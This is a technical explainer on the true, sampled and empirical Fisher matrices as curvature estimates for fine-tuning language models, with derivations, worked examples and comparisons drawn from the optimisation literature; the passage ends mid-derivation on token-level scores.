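# The empirical Fisher matrix as a curvature estimate in language-model fine-tuning, and when it departs from the true Fisher

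## Log-likelihood, curvature and the two Fisher matrices

The Fisher information matrix describes how fast a probability model's distribution changes as its parameters change. For a language model, the parameters are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and the distribution is the one the model assigns to possible texts. Engineers often use the matrix to approximate the curvature of the training loss, which indicates how far an update can safely go and which parameters a task depends on. Computing the Fisher matrix requires outputs from the model itself. The empirical Fisher matrix uses the answers in the training data instead. It takes little compute and appears in many methods, but researchers have argued since at least 2014 over how much information about curvature it retains.

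### Language models and the score

A language model reads a text and produces one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one). The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities: token $y$ gets $\exp(z_y)$ divided by the sum of $\exp(z_i)$ over the whole vocabulary. A response is a sequence of tokens, so its log-probability is a sum over positions:

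$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_{<t}$ the part of the response before position $t$, and $\theta$ the list of parameters.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of prompts with chosen responses, and makes those responses more probable. Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, write the objective in the standard way for their fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. The loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the $N$ training pairs:

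$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)$$

The score is the gradient of one output's log-probability with respect to the parameters, $s_\theta(x,y) = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. It has one entry per parameter, and a positive entry means raising that parameter slightly makes the output more likely. The gradient of the loss is minus the average score of the training responses.

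If the outputs come from the model, the score averages to zero. The probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, whatever the parameters, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[s_\theta(x,y)] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)} = \nabla \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Raising the probability of one response lowers the total probability of the others, so the average score over responses sampled from the model is zero. Training responses come from a different distribution, so their average score is usually not zero, and gradient descent follows this average.

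### Why curvature matters

The one-parameter loss $L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, with $a > 0$, has slope $a\theta$ and curvature $a$, the rate at which the slope changes. A gradient step of size $\eta$ moves $\theta$ to $(1-\eta a)\theta$. The parameter converges to the minimum at zero if $\eta$ is below $2/a$, but overshoots it by more at each step if $\eta$ is above $2/a$. The larger the curvature, the smaller $\eta$ must be for gradient descent to converge.

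A single step size works poorly for parameters with very different curvatures. Suppose one parameter has curvature 100 and another has curvature 1. With a step size of 0.01, the first reaches its minimum in one step, while the second covers only one percent of its remaining distance per step and still has 37 percent of the original distance left after a hundred steps. Dividing each slope by its own curvature would bring both parameters to their minimum in one step.

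With many parameters, the matrix of second derivatives $H$, the Hessian, takes the place of $a$. Its diagonal holds each parameter's own curvature, and its other entries record how moving one parameter changes the slope in another. For a small change $\delta$ in the parameters,

$$L(\theta+\delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta$$

When $H$ is positive definite, the right-hand side has its minimum at $\delta = -H^{-1}\nabla L$, which is the Newton update.

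Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, gives two reasons why this can't be used in its plain form on neural networks. The first is that the Hessian of a model with $n$ parameters has $n^2$ entries. For eight billion parameters, that is $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ numbers, or about 128 million terabytes at two bytes each, even before inverting the matrix. The second is that a network's Hessian can have negative curvature in some directions. The quadratic approximation then has no lowest point, and the method can propose huge, useless updates. A substitute for the Hessian therefore needs to be smaller and have no negative curvature.

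### The true, empirical and sampled Fisher

Each Fisher matrix below is an average, over the training prompts, of the outer product of the score with itself, $s s^\top$. The matrices differ in where the outputs come from.

The **true Fisher** takes the expectation over every output the model could give, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

$$F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n)}\left[ s_\theta(x_n,y)\, s_\theta(x_n,y)^\top \right]$$

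The **empirical Fisher** uses the one response that the dataset supplies for each prompt, and draws nothing from the model:

$$\tilde F(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} s_\theta(x_n,y_n)\, s_\theta(x_n,y_n)^\top$$

The **sampled Fisher** draws $M$ outputs $\tilde y_{n,1}, \dots, \tilde y_{n,M}$ from the model for each prompt and averages over those:

$$\hat F(\theta) = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{n,m} s_\theta(x_n,\tilde y_{n,m})\, s_\theta(x_n,\tilde y_{n,m})^\top$$

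The sampled version is an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher even at $M=1$, and it converges to the true Fisher as $M$ grows. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) illustrate this convergence on a small network in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*. The empirical Fisher is not a Monte Carlo (random-sampling) estimate of the true Fisher, although its name and its resemblance to the $M=1$ case suggest that it is. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that it uses training labels, which are not drawn from the model.

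The difference shows up in a toy model that answers a prompt with "yes" or "no" and whose only parameter is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If $p$ is the probability of "yes", the score is $1-p$ for "yes" and $-p$ for "no". At $p = 0.9$ the squared scores are 0.01 and 0.81. The true Fisher is their average under the model's probabilities, $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.81 = 0.09$. The second derivative of the loss is also $p(1-p) = 0.09$, whichever answer is in the dataset. The empirical Fisher is 0.01 if the training answer is "yes", which is nine times too small, and 0.81 if it is "no", which is nine times too large.

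A single draw from the model gives one of the same two numbers, so any one sampled estimate is just as far off. Over many draws, however, 0.81 comes up one time in ten, and the average settles at 0.09. Repeating the empirical calculation on the same training answer gives the same result each time. Its average would reach 0.09 only if the dataset held many such prompts and "no" was the answer to a tenth of them, matching the model's probabilities.

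The sampled version is practical for language models. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026), a study of a reinforcement-learning method for language models, estimates the Fisher's diagonal from a single averaged gradient. It draws a response to each of $B$ prompts from the current policy (the model seen as a distribution over responses), averages the $B$ scores, squares each entry of the average and multiplies by $B$. The estimate is unbiased because the products of scores from different prompts average to zero.

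### The true Fisher as a measure of change in the output distribution

The KL divergence is the standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another: the average, under the first, of the difference between the two log-probabilities. It is zero when they coincide. For a model before and after a small parameter step $\delta$, expanding the log-probability to second order gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\delta}) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta]^\top \delta \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top\, \mathbb{E}\!\left[\nabla^2 \log p_\theta\right] \delta$$

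with both expectations over the model's own outputs. The first term vanishes, since the mean score is zero. For the second, the rules of differentiation give

$$\nabla^2 \log p_\theta = \frac{\nabla^2 p_\theta}{p_\theta} - s_\theta s_\theta^\top$$

and the fraction also averages to zero, because $\sum_y \nabla^2 p_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla^2 1 = 0$. What remains is the Fisher:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\theta+\delta}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F(\theta)\, \delta$$

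A small step in a direction with a large Fisher value therefore changes the model's behaviour a lot. In the yes/no model, moving the parameter by 0.1 should give a divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.09 \times 0.01 = 0.00045$, and the exact value is 0.00044. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, list the conditions for the general result: the set of possible outputs must not depend on the parameters, the probabilities and the divergence must be twice continuously differentiable, and it must be valid to move the derivatives inside the sums. Softmax satisfies the first condition because it gives every token a positive probability.

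Both cancellations in this derivation depend on weighting outputs by the model's own probabilities. Averages over the training answers have no such guarantee, and there the two ways of writing the Fisher come apart:

| Source of the outputs | Average of $-\nabla^2 \log p_\theta$ | Average of $s_\theta s_\theta^\top$ |
|---|---|---|
| The model | True Fisher | True Fisher |
| The training data | Hessian of the loss | Empirical Fisher |

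The true Fisher and the Hessian are both averages of second derivatives, taken over different outputs, so one can plausibly approximate the other. The empirical Fisher uses the same outputs as the Hessian but is generally not an average of second derivatives. Martens therefore warns against treating the shared outputs as evidence that it approximates the Hessian well.

A second link ties the true Fisher to the loss. The Hessian splits into a part that comes from how the loss bends as the logits change, and a part that comes from how the logits themselves bend as the parameters change. The first part is the Gauss–Newton matrix. For a single next-token prediction with softmax and cross-entropy (the negative log-probability of the right token), it is

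$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n J_n^\top \left(\mathrm{diag}(p_n) - p_n p_n^\top\right) J_n$$

where $J_n$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the parameters and $p_n$ is the vector of token probabilities. No training label appears in this formula. That is why $G$ equals the true Fisher on the same inputs: averaging over the model's outputs has nothing left to change. It also never has negative curvature. The price is the missing second part of the Hessian, which Kunstner and colleagues bound by the size of the model's remaining errors on the training data.

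### From a matrix to an update

A preconditioner is a matrix $B$ whose inverse multiplies the gradient, making the update $-\eta B^{-1}\nabla L$. It shortens the step in directions where $B$ is large, lengthens it in directions where $B$ is small, and generally changes its overall direction. Setting $B = H$ gives Newton's method, and setting $B = F$ gives the natural gradient, which goes back to *Natural Gradient Works Efficiently in Learning* (Amari, 1998).

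Ordinary gradient descent follows the steepest direction only if Euclidean distance is the right measure of distance between parameter settings. An earlier paper by Amari, *Neural Learning in Structured Parameter Spaces*, proves that when a matrix $G$ defines the squared length of a small step, the steepest direction is $-G^{-1}\nabla L$ (here $G$ denotes a general distance matrix, not Gauss–Newton). For probability models, it uses the Fisher matrix as $G$. The natural gradient therefore gives the largest drop in loss for a fixed small change in the model's output distribution, and for very small steps the result does not depend on how the model is parameterised.

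Natural gradient methods could greatly speed up training on small networks. Park, Amari and Fukumizu (2000), in *Adaptive natural gradient learning algorithms for various stochastic models*, kept a running estimate of the inverse Fisher for a network with ten hidden units that predicted a chaotic time series. Their method reached the target error in about 502 learning cycles on average, against 836,480 for ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Each cycle took far longer, so total computing time fell less sharply, to 6.4 percent of the time ordinary gradient descent needed. Their formula averages over outputs under the model, so this is evidence for the true Fisher, and the full matrix is small enough to store for a network of that size.

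Practical methods rarely invert a raw Fisher matrix, because directions with almost no curvature would receive very large updates. Damping prevents this by adding a multiple of the identity matrix, so the update uses $(B + \lambda I)^{-1}$ and divides by $c + \lambda$ along a direction with curvature $c$. When $\lambda$ is very large, it dominates $B$ and the update approaches ordinary gradient descent with a small step. Martens interprets damping as a way to keep the update inside the region where the quadratic approximation holds, and concludes that no fixed $\lambda$ suits a whole training run. Some works sum over examples instead of averaging, which multiplies the matrix by $N$ and changes the effect of a given $\lambda$.

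Large models require a further approximation, the diagonal Fisher, which keeps one number per parameter. For the empirical version, the entry for parameter $j$ is the average of $(\partial \log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)/\partial \theta_j)^2$ over the training pairs. A program can add up these squares one example at a time without forming the full matrix. The diagonal discards all information about how parameters interact. The Adam optimiser stores a related but different quantity, a running average of squared batch gradients.

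### One name for different matrices

The word "empirical" has two meanings in this literature. In statistics, the Fisher information of a model with inputs and outputs involves an average over the true distribution of inputs. That distribution is unknown, so statisticians use the training inputs instead and call the result empirical, while still averaging the outputs under the model. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2018) use the term this way in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, and their formula contains no training labels. Machine-learning researchers usually call this matrix "the Fisher" and keep "empirical" for the one with observed outputs. Kunstner and colleagues trace the statistical usage to work following Amari and Park and consider it more accurate, but they adopt the machine-learning terms. Mahdavinia and colleagues use a third set of names.

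| Inputs | Outputs | Statistics | Machine learning | Mahdavinia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | Model | Fisher | No separate name | True FIM |
| Training set | Model | Empirical Fisher | Fisher | Expected Empirical FIM |
| Training set | Training set | No standard name | Empirical Fisher | Observed Empirical FIM |

"FIM" stands for Fisher information matrix. In statistics, "observed information" means the negative second derivative of the log-likelihood at the data. This is the Hessian of the loss up to a factor of $N$, and it differs from the "observed" matrix in the table.

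The confusion appears in current work on language models. *MixSD* (2026), on teaching models new knowledge, reports a "Fisher" computed by squaring the gradients of reference answers to 979 benchmark questions. In machine-learning terms, this is a diagonal empirical Fisher. The confusion can also change a method. Kunstner and colleagues note that third parties have re-implemented algorithms designed for the true Fisher using the empirical Fisher instead.

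### What the substitution has to preserve

The empirical Fisher is convenient because it needs no generated text and, according to Martens, adds almost no computation when the gradient is already being computed. *Complete-SVD* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, also argues that it is logical to evaluate the score at the correct label because that label matters most for the loss. This is a good reason to expect the matrix to reflect the training gradient, but a weaker reason to expect it to reflect curvature. In the yes/no model, the curvature was the same for either label, while the squared score differed by a factor of 81.

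Pang and colleagues show how easy it is to move from the true Fisher to the empirical one. Their proposition about KL divergence concerns the true Fisher, but their measurements, on models of up to eight billion parameters, use the diagonal empirical Fisher of the observed responses, which they describe more carefully as the sensitivity of the observed data's log-likelihood. They use it only to compare layers, so an error that multiplied every entry by the same factor would not affect the comparison. That error would affect an optimiser with a fixed step size, and an optimiser that uses the full matrix also needs the directions to be right. The question is therefore whether replacing the model's outputs with the observed ones preserves the curvature information and, if only some of it survives, whether that is the part a given method uses.

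## Theory: when the two matrices agree and when they part

The Fisher matrix is linked to curvature through two identities, derived above for outputs drawn from the model. The score averages to zero, and the average outer product of the score with itself equals the average negative Hessian of the log-probability. If the outputs come from a dataset, neither identity has to hold, and a short calculation gives the error in each.

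### The term that does not cancel

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the data pair prompt $x$ with output $y$. Averaging the second derivatives of the log-probability over $q$ gives

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\nabla^2 \log p_\theta\right] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[s_\theta s_\theta^\top\right] - \sum_y q(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla^2 p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

When $q$ equals $p_\theta$, the two cancel and the last sum is zero. For any other $q$, each output keeps a weight of $q/p_\theta$, and the sum is generally not zero. Outputs that are common in the data but improbable under the model get the largest weights. The average score, $\sum_y q\,\nabla p_\theta / p_\theta$, is also generally nonzero, because it is the derivative of a constant only if $q = p_\theta$.

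Over a whole training set the relation becomes

$$H = \tilde F - R, \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\nabla^2 p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)}{p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)}$$

Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) write it in this form in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples. Using the empirical Fisher as the Hessian assumes that $R$ is negligible. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026), another paper on the noise in SGD, makes this assumption explicitly. It derives the identity for outputs drawn from the model, then assumes that the model's distribution nearly matches the data's near convergence, and replaces the average over model outputs with the average over the data.

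### One prediction, in logits

$R$ contains second derivatives of the whole network, so it is hard to picture. A single next-token prediction is much simpler if the logits themselves are the parameters. Let $p$ and $q$ now be the vectors of token probabilities under the model and in the data, and let $e_y$ be the vector with a 1 at token $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The score with respect to the logits is $e_y - p$. Averaging its outer product over the model's outputs gives the true Fisher, and averaging over the data's outputs gives the expected value of the empirical Fisher:

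$$F_z = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\tilde F_z] = \mathrm{diag}(q) - qq^\top + (q-p)(q-p)^\top$$

The true Fisher is the covariance of $e_y$ when the model picks the token. The empirical Fisher is the covariance when the data pick it, plus the outer product of the average score $q - p$. With $d = q - p$, the gap between them is

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde F_z] - F_z = \mathrm{diag}(d) - d p^\top - p d^\top$$

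so it is proportional to the mismatch and disappears when the mismatch does. For the diagonal entry of token $i$ it equals $(q_i - p_i)(1 - 2p_i)$.

As a function of the logits, the loss is $\log \sum_i \exp(z_i) - z_y$. The observed token enters only through $-z_y$, which is linear and has no second derivative. The Hessian in the logits is therefore $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ whatever the label, the same as the true Fisher. *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning* (2017) gives the general condition for the Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices to be equal, which is that the loss has the same expected second derivatives in the network's outputs under the data as under the model. Softmax with cross-entropy always meets this condition because those second derivatives don't depend on the label.

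A dataset usually has one answer per context, so $q$ equals $e_y$ and the empirical Fisher reduces to a single outer product, $(e_y - p)(e_y - p)^\top$. *Complete-SVD* points out that in language models, this matrix penalises a change in the logits at each token only if it alters the observed token's log-probability, so the matrix covers only one direction.

Suppose a model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the observed token is the first. Moving the logits in the direction $v = (0, 2, -3)$ does not change that token's log-probability to first order, because $v$ is zero at that token and its mean under the model is also zero, $0.3 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0$. The empirical Fisher therefore gives zero curvature along $v$. The true Fisher gives the variance of $v$ under the model, $0.3 \times 4 + 0.2 \times 9 = 3$, which is also the second derivative of the loss. A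 preconditioner built from this one example would treat the loss as flat along $v$. Each further example can add at most one missing direction, so the rank of the empirical Fisher cannot exceed the number of observed predictions.

### Two outcomes, with numbers

With two possible answers and one logit, the formulas reduce to $p(1-p)$ for the true Fisher and $q(1-q) + (q-p)^2$ for the expected empirical Fisher. If the label is certain, $q = 1$ and the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$. The ratio of empirical to true is then

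$$\frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Model's probability for the observed answer | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher | Ratio | Gradient size divided by true Fisher | Gradient size divided by empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 99 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 1/99 | 1.01 | 100 |

The empirical Fisher overstates curvature on answers to which the model assigns low probability and understates it on answers the model has memorised. As the last two columns show, dividing the gradient by the empirical Fisher without damping gives the smallest step where the model is most wrong and the largest where it is nearly right, the reverse of what the true Fisher gives.

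The same ratio holds for the observed token's own logit with a vocabulary of any size. Kunstner and colleagues note that in two-class problems the two matrices are equal when both predicted probabilities are one half. With more than two tokens, a uniform prediction makes only their traces (the sums of the diagonal entries) equal. The true Fisher spreads that total over every direction that changes the probabilities, while the empirical Fisher puts all of it in one direction.

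Many contexts have several reasonable continuations, so the label can vary for the same context. In the earlier yes/no model with $p = 0.9$, the true Fisher is 0.09. If 70 percent of the answers in the data are "yes", the expected empirical Fisher is $0.7 \times 0.3 + (0.9 - 0.7)^2 = 0.25$, nearly three times the true value. If all the answers are "yes", it is 0.01, one ninth of the true value. When the model's probability is above one half, the empirical Fisher is therefore too large if the model is overconfident and too small if it is underconfident.

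### From logits to parameters

The chain rule carries these results to the network's parameters. The score for training pair $n$ is $J_n^\top(e_{y_n} - p_n)$, with $J_n$ the derivatives of the logits as before. The true Fisher is then the Gauss–Newton formula already given, and the empirical Fisher differs from it only in the middle factor:

$$\tilde F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n J_n^\top (e_{y_n}-p_n)(e_{y_n}-p_n)^\top J_n$$

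The Hessian picks up a further piece, because the logits are themselves curved functions of the parameters:

$$H = F + \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \sum_i \left(p_{n,i} - [i = y_n]\right)\nabla^2 z_{n,i}$$

Here $[i = y_n]$ is 1 for the observed token and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the residual term, the part of the Hessian that the Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out. It weights the curvature of each logit by the model's error on that logit. If training changes only the final linear layer, the logits are linear in the parameters, so the residual term is zero and the true Fisher is the exact Hessian. The empirical Fisher still has its error of $(1-p)/p$ in this case, so the network's nonlinearity does not cause that error.

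Kunstner and colleagues bound the residual term. Suppose no logit has a curvature larger than $\beta$ in any direction. The spectral norm of $H - G$, which is the largest error in curvature along any direction, is then at most $\beta$ times the average over examples of the summed absolute errors on the logits. (The printed proposition has the norm squared, but the proof bounds the norm itself.) For softmax with an observed answer those errors add up to $2(1 - p_n(y_n))$: the observed token falls short by $1 - p_n(y_n)$ and the other tokens share the same amount in excess. Hence

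$$\|H - F\| \le 2\beta \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(1 - p_n(y_n)\right)$$

A model that gives its training tokens an average probability of 0.9 has a gap of at most $0.2\beta$.

The bound applies to the absolute gap. With softmax, $F$ also shrinks roughly in proportion to $1-p$ as the model becomes certain, so a small gap may still be a sizeable fraction of the remaining curvature. That fraction depends on the size of the logits' second derivatives relative to their first derivatives. The true Fisher is therefore a justified approximation to the Hessian, though not always a close one.

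### Is the empirical Fisher a Gauss–Newton matrix?

One defence of the empirical Fisher is that it is a Gauss–Newton matrix and therefore a curvature matrix in its own right. Kunstner and colleagues find this argument in the review *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016), which also lists needing only first derivatives of the model as an advantage of Gauss–Newton matrices.

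The claim is correct as algebra. A Gauss–Newton matrix comes from splitting the loss into an inner function of the parameters and an outer function applied to the result. It keeps the second derivatives of the outer function and treats the inner one as linear. Suppose the inner function is the probability of the observed answer, and the outer function is $-\log$. The second derivative of $-\log b$ is $1/b^2$, so the matrix for one example is

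$$\frac{1}{p_\theta^2}\nabla p_\theta \nabla p_\theta^\top = s_\theta s_\theta^\top$$

Summed over the data and divided by $N$, this is the empirical Fisher. But the definition allows the split to fall anywhere, and the result depends heavily on where it falls:

| The inner function computes | The outer function is | Resulting matrix |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters, unchanged | The whole loss | Hessian |
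| The logits | Softmax and negative logarithm | True Fisher |
| The probabilities | Negative logarithm | Empirical Fisher |
| The log-probabilities | Minus the observed entry | Zero |

All four rows describe the same model and loss. The last matrix is zero because its outer function is linear and so has zero second derivatives. The same construction can give either the exact Hessian or a zero matrix, so the fact that a matrix fits this construction is not evidence that it approximates the Hessian accurately.

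Accuracy depends on the term that the split discards, which is the slope of the outer function times the curvature of the inner one. With logits as the inner function, the slope is $p - e_y$, which shrinks as the fit improves. With probabilities, the slope is $-1/b$, whose magnitude is at least 1 even for a perfect prediction. The discarded term is then $-\nabla^2 p_\theta / p_\theta$, the same quantity whose average is $-R$. In the two-outcome case at $p = 0.99$, it accounts for 0.0098 of a total curvature of 0.0099, so the empirical Fisher retains about one percent of the curvature. Kunstner and colleagues raise the same objection using least squares, where this split separates the logarithm from the exponential in $\log\exp$ and keeps only the curvature of the logarithm.

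They propose to amend the definition so that a split counts as Gauss–Newton only if, for each example, the inner function can reach a value where the outer function's slope is zero. Different examples may reach it at different parameter settings. The amendment rules out the empirical Fisher, as intended. Taken literally, it also rules out the standard split for softmax with observed labels, because $p - e_y$ reaches zero only with infinite logits. Requiring only that the slope can come arbitrarily close to zero would keep the standard split and still exclude the empirical Fisher.

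Martens repeats a recommendation from Nicol Schraudolph, who generalised the Gauss–Newton matrix in 2002, to put as much of the computation as possible into the outer function while keeping it convex, because the method linearises only the inner function. Under this rule, softmax belongs with the loss. A program that instead treats softmax as the network's last layer and applies a general Gauss–Newton routine to the probabilities will compute the empirical Fisher. Martens also reports that he and Schraudolph both compared the two matrices in neural-network optimisation, and that the Gauss–Newton matrix performed much better.

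### Does it become accurate near a minimum?

The more common defence is that the error goes away as training succeeds. *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) argues that the Hessian of the expected loss equals the Fisher at the true parameters, and that the two stay close when the current parameters are near the true ones. The paper uses this to equate the covariance of the gradients with the Hessian.

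Kunstner and colleagues give two conditions for the argument to hold. The model must be well specified, meaning that some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution of answers exactly, and there must be enough data for training to recover that distribution. The empirical Fisher at the minimum then converges to the true Fisher as the number of examples grows, and both converge to the Hessian. A low loss or a zero gradient does not by itself guarantee this convergence.

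A one-parameter example shows why. A model assigns "yes" the logit $\theta x$, where half the prompts have $x = 1$ and half have $x = 2$. In unlimited data, "yes" is the answer to 95 percent of the $x=1$ prompts and 80 percent of the $x=2$ prompts. The loss is lowest at $\theta = \ln 3$, where the model predicts 75 and 90 percent. The errors on the two groups cancel in the gradient, which is exactly zero. They do not cancel in the squared scores:

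$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1875 + 4 \times 0.09) = 0.274, \qquad \tilde F = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.0875 + 4 \times 0.17) = 0.384$$

The logit is linear in $\theta$, so the true Fisher equals the Hessian exactly. At the minimum, the empirical Fisher is 40 percent larger than the Hessian, and more data will not change that, because no value of $\theta$ fits both groups.

Zhang and colleagues object more broadly that the approximation is invalid for any solution found in practice. Their objection applies to a model flexible enough to fit each label separately, as large networks often are, but not to every model. They reason that training labels are fixed, so a model that matched the data would have to give every observed label a probability of 1, which softmax can only do with infinite weights. But $R$ is an average over examples, so it can vanish without the model matching every label individually. Suppose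 a model has only one logit, shared by all prompts, and 90 percent of the labels are "yes". Training stops at $p = 0.9$, where the weight is finite and the empirical Fisher equals the true one, 0.09, even though every label is fixed.

They also object that the two matrices have different units. Doubling the loss doubles the Hessian but quadruples the products of gradients, so the two can't stay in a fixed proportion for losses in general. The two can be equal when the loss is the unscaled negative log-likelihood. If a training program multiplies that loss by a weight $c$, it multiplies the squared gradients by $c^2$ but the curvature only by $c$, and the user has to correct for the difference.

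Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, ask how fast the matrices approach each other as the model approaches the data. They show that the squared gap between the two Fisher matrices is at most a constant times the $\chi^2$ divergence between data and model, where the constant limits the size of the squared scores. For an observed answer of probability $p$, this divergence is $(1-p)/p$, the same expression as the ratio in the two-outcome table. It explodes when the model gives an observed answer a tiny probability, which the loss barely registers. Two sets of a hundred predictions illustrate this:

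| Probabilities of the observed answers | Average loss | Average $\chi^2$ | True Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 99 at 0.99, one at 0.0001 | 0.102 | 100 | 0.0098 | 0.0101 |

The Fisher values assume two outcomes and a single logit shared by all hundred predictions. The losses are almost equal while the divergences differ by a factor of 900, so the loss is a poor guide to the bound, as Thomas and colleagues warn. The bound is also a poor guide to the actual gap between the matrices. The set with the larger divergence has nearly identical matrices, because the empirical Fisher's excess on the one surprising answer nearly cancels its shortfall on the other 99. This cancellation depends on all the predictions sharing one parameter. If the surprising answer depended on a different parameter from the rest, the empirical Fisher would be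 9,999 times the true Fisher for that parameter and 1/99 of it for the other.

Thomas and colleagues compared the matrices in trained networks, shrinking images to 7 by 7 pixels so that they could compute every matrix exactly. They trained five small architectures on three image datasets. The true and empirical Fisher differed considerably, even at some low training losses. After an early phase of training, however, the Hessian and both Fisher matrices had very high cosine similarity. The true Fisher was also close to the Hessian in scale, while the empirical Fisher was larger. A minority of confident mistakes would produce this kind of excess.

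Zhang and colleagues find a similar pattern of preserved directions and distorted sizes. Near a minimum, the covariance of SGD's gradients is the empirical Fisher divided by the batch size. In the fully connected layers they studied, the diagonal entries of this covariance grow as a power of the Hessian's. They prove that the exponent lies between 1 and 2 wherever such a power law holds. With cross-entropy they measure exponents above 1, which exaggerate the differences between parameters but keep their order. In the two-outcome model, the exponent is 1 when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data, because the two matrices are then equal. It is 2 on memorised answers, where the true Fisher is about $1-p$ and the empirical Fisher is $(1-p)^2$.

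### What the conditions mean for a fine-tuned language model

A language model is well specified if some setting of its trainable parameters gives every continuation the probability with which the source of the data would have written it. Softmax can represent almost any distribution over tokens if the logits can take any values, but the network limits which combinations of logits are possible. In Llama 3 8B, according to *Complete-SVD*, the final layer computes logits for about 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers. Fine-tuning methods that train only a small part of the network restrict the possible distributions further. Nobody can check directly whether a model is well specified, because a typical dataset has one response per prompt and so doesn't show how likely the alternatives were. Good overall calibration wouldn't be enough evidence, because errors on different kinds of prompts can offset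 each other, as in the example with two groups.

The need for enough data is harder to meet, because fine-tuning sets are small compared with the billions of parameters in the model, and training often passes over the same responses several times. Kunstner and colleagues observe that heavily overparameterised networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. The individual gradients and the empirical Fisher then approach zero, while the Hessian generally stays nonzero. This difference is greatest in regression. With softmax, the true Fisher and the Hessian also shrink, but the empirical Fisher shrinks faster, as the square of the remaining error.

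Memorisation therefore changes the relative weight of different tokens as well as the overall scale. If the model predicts one token with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.5, then in the two-outcome case the true Fisher of the second token is about 25 times that of the first, while its empirical Fisher is 2,500 times that of the first. Parameters that matter mainly for what the model has already learned can look almost irrelevant under the empirical Fisher.

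Computing the empirical Fisher on held-out responses would remove this effect, because the model has not been fitted to them. Misspecification would remain, however, and an overfitted model tends to be overconfident on new text, which makes the empirical Fisher larger. The same model's empirical Fisher could therefore be too small on its training set and too large on held-out data.

The parameters are also away from any minimum during much of fine-tuning. Kunstner and colleagues consider a match between model and data very unlikely before the parameters have adapted to the data. The problem is milder for a pretrained language model than for a randomly initialised network, since the pretrained model already predicts ordinary text well. The match may be fairly good from the start on common words. But on new facts or an unfamiliar format, the model can give the observed tokens very low probabilities.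 The empirical Fisher then starts far too large and ends far too small as the model learns the answers, passing through the correct size at a different time for each token.

The response distribution is guaranteed to match the model's only when the responses are fresh samples from the current model. The empirical average over those responses is then the sampled Fisher, which is an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher until the next update changes the model.

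## Theory for text: tokens, sequences and batches

The toy examples so far contained one prediction each. A fine-tuning response contains many, and training usually processes many responses at once. Anyone computing a Fisher matrix for a language model therefore has to decide whether to square the score of each token, the summed score of each response, or the summed score of a whole batch. After rescaling, all three have the same expected value if the outputs are sampled from the model, but they can differ by orders of magnitude on observed text.

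### From tokens to responses

The log-probability of a response is a sum over positions, so its score is a sum of token scores $\xi_t = \nabla \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. The outer product then has two kinds of terms:

$$s s^\top = \sum_t \xi_t \xi_t^\top + \sum_{u \neq t} \xi_u \xi_t^\top$$

Suppose the model generates the response, and take a position $u$ earlier than $t$. The tokens before $t$ determine $\xi_u$. The model then draws $y_t$ from its own distribution, and over that draw $\xi_t$ averages to zero. Hence

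$$\mathbb{E}\left[\xi_u \xi_t^\top\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\xi_u\, \mathbb{E}[\xi_t \mid x, y_{<t}]^\top\right] = 0$$

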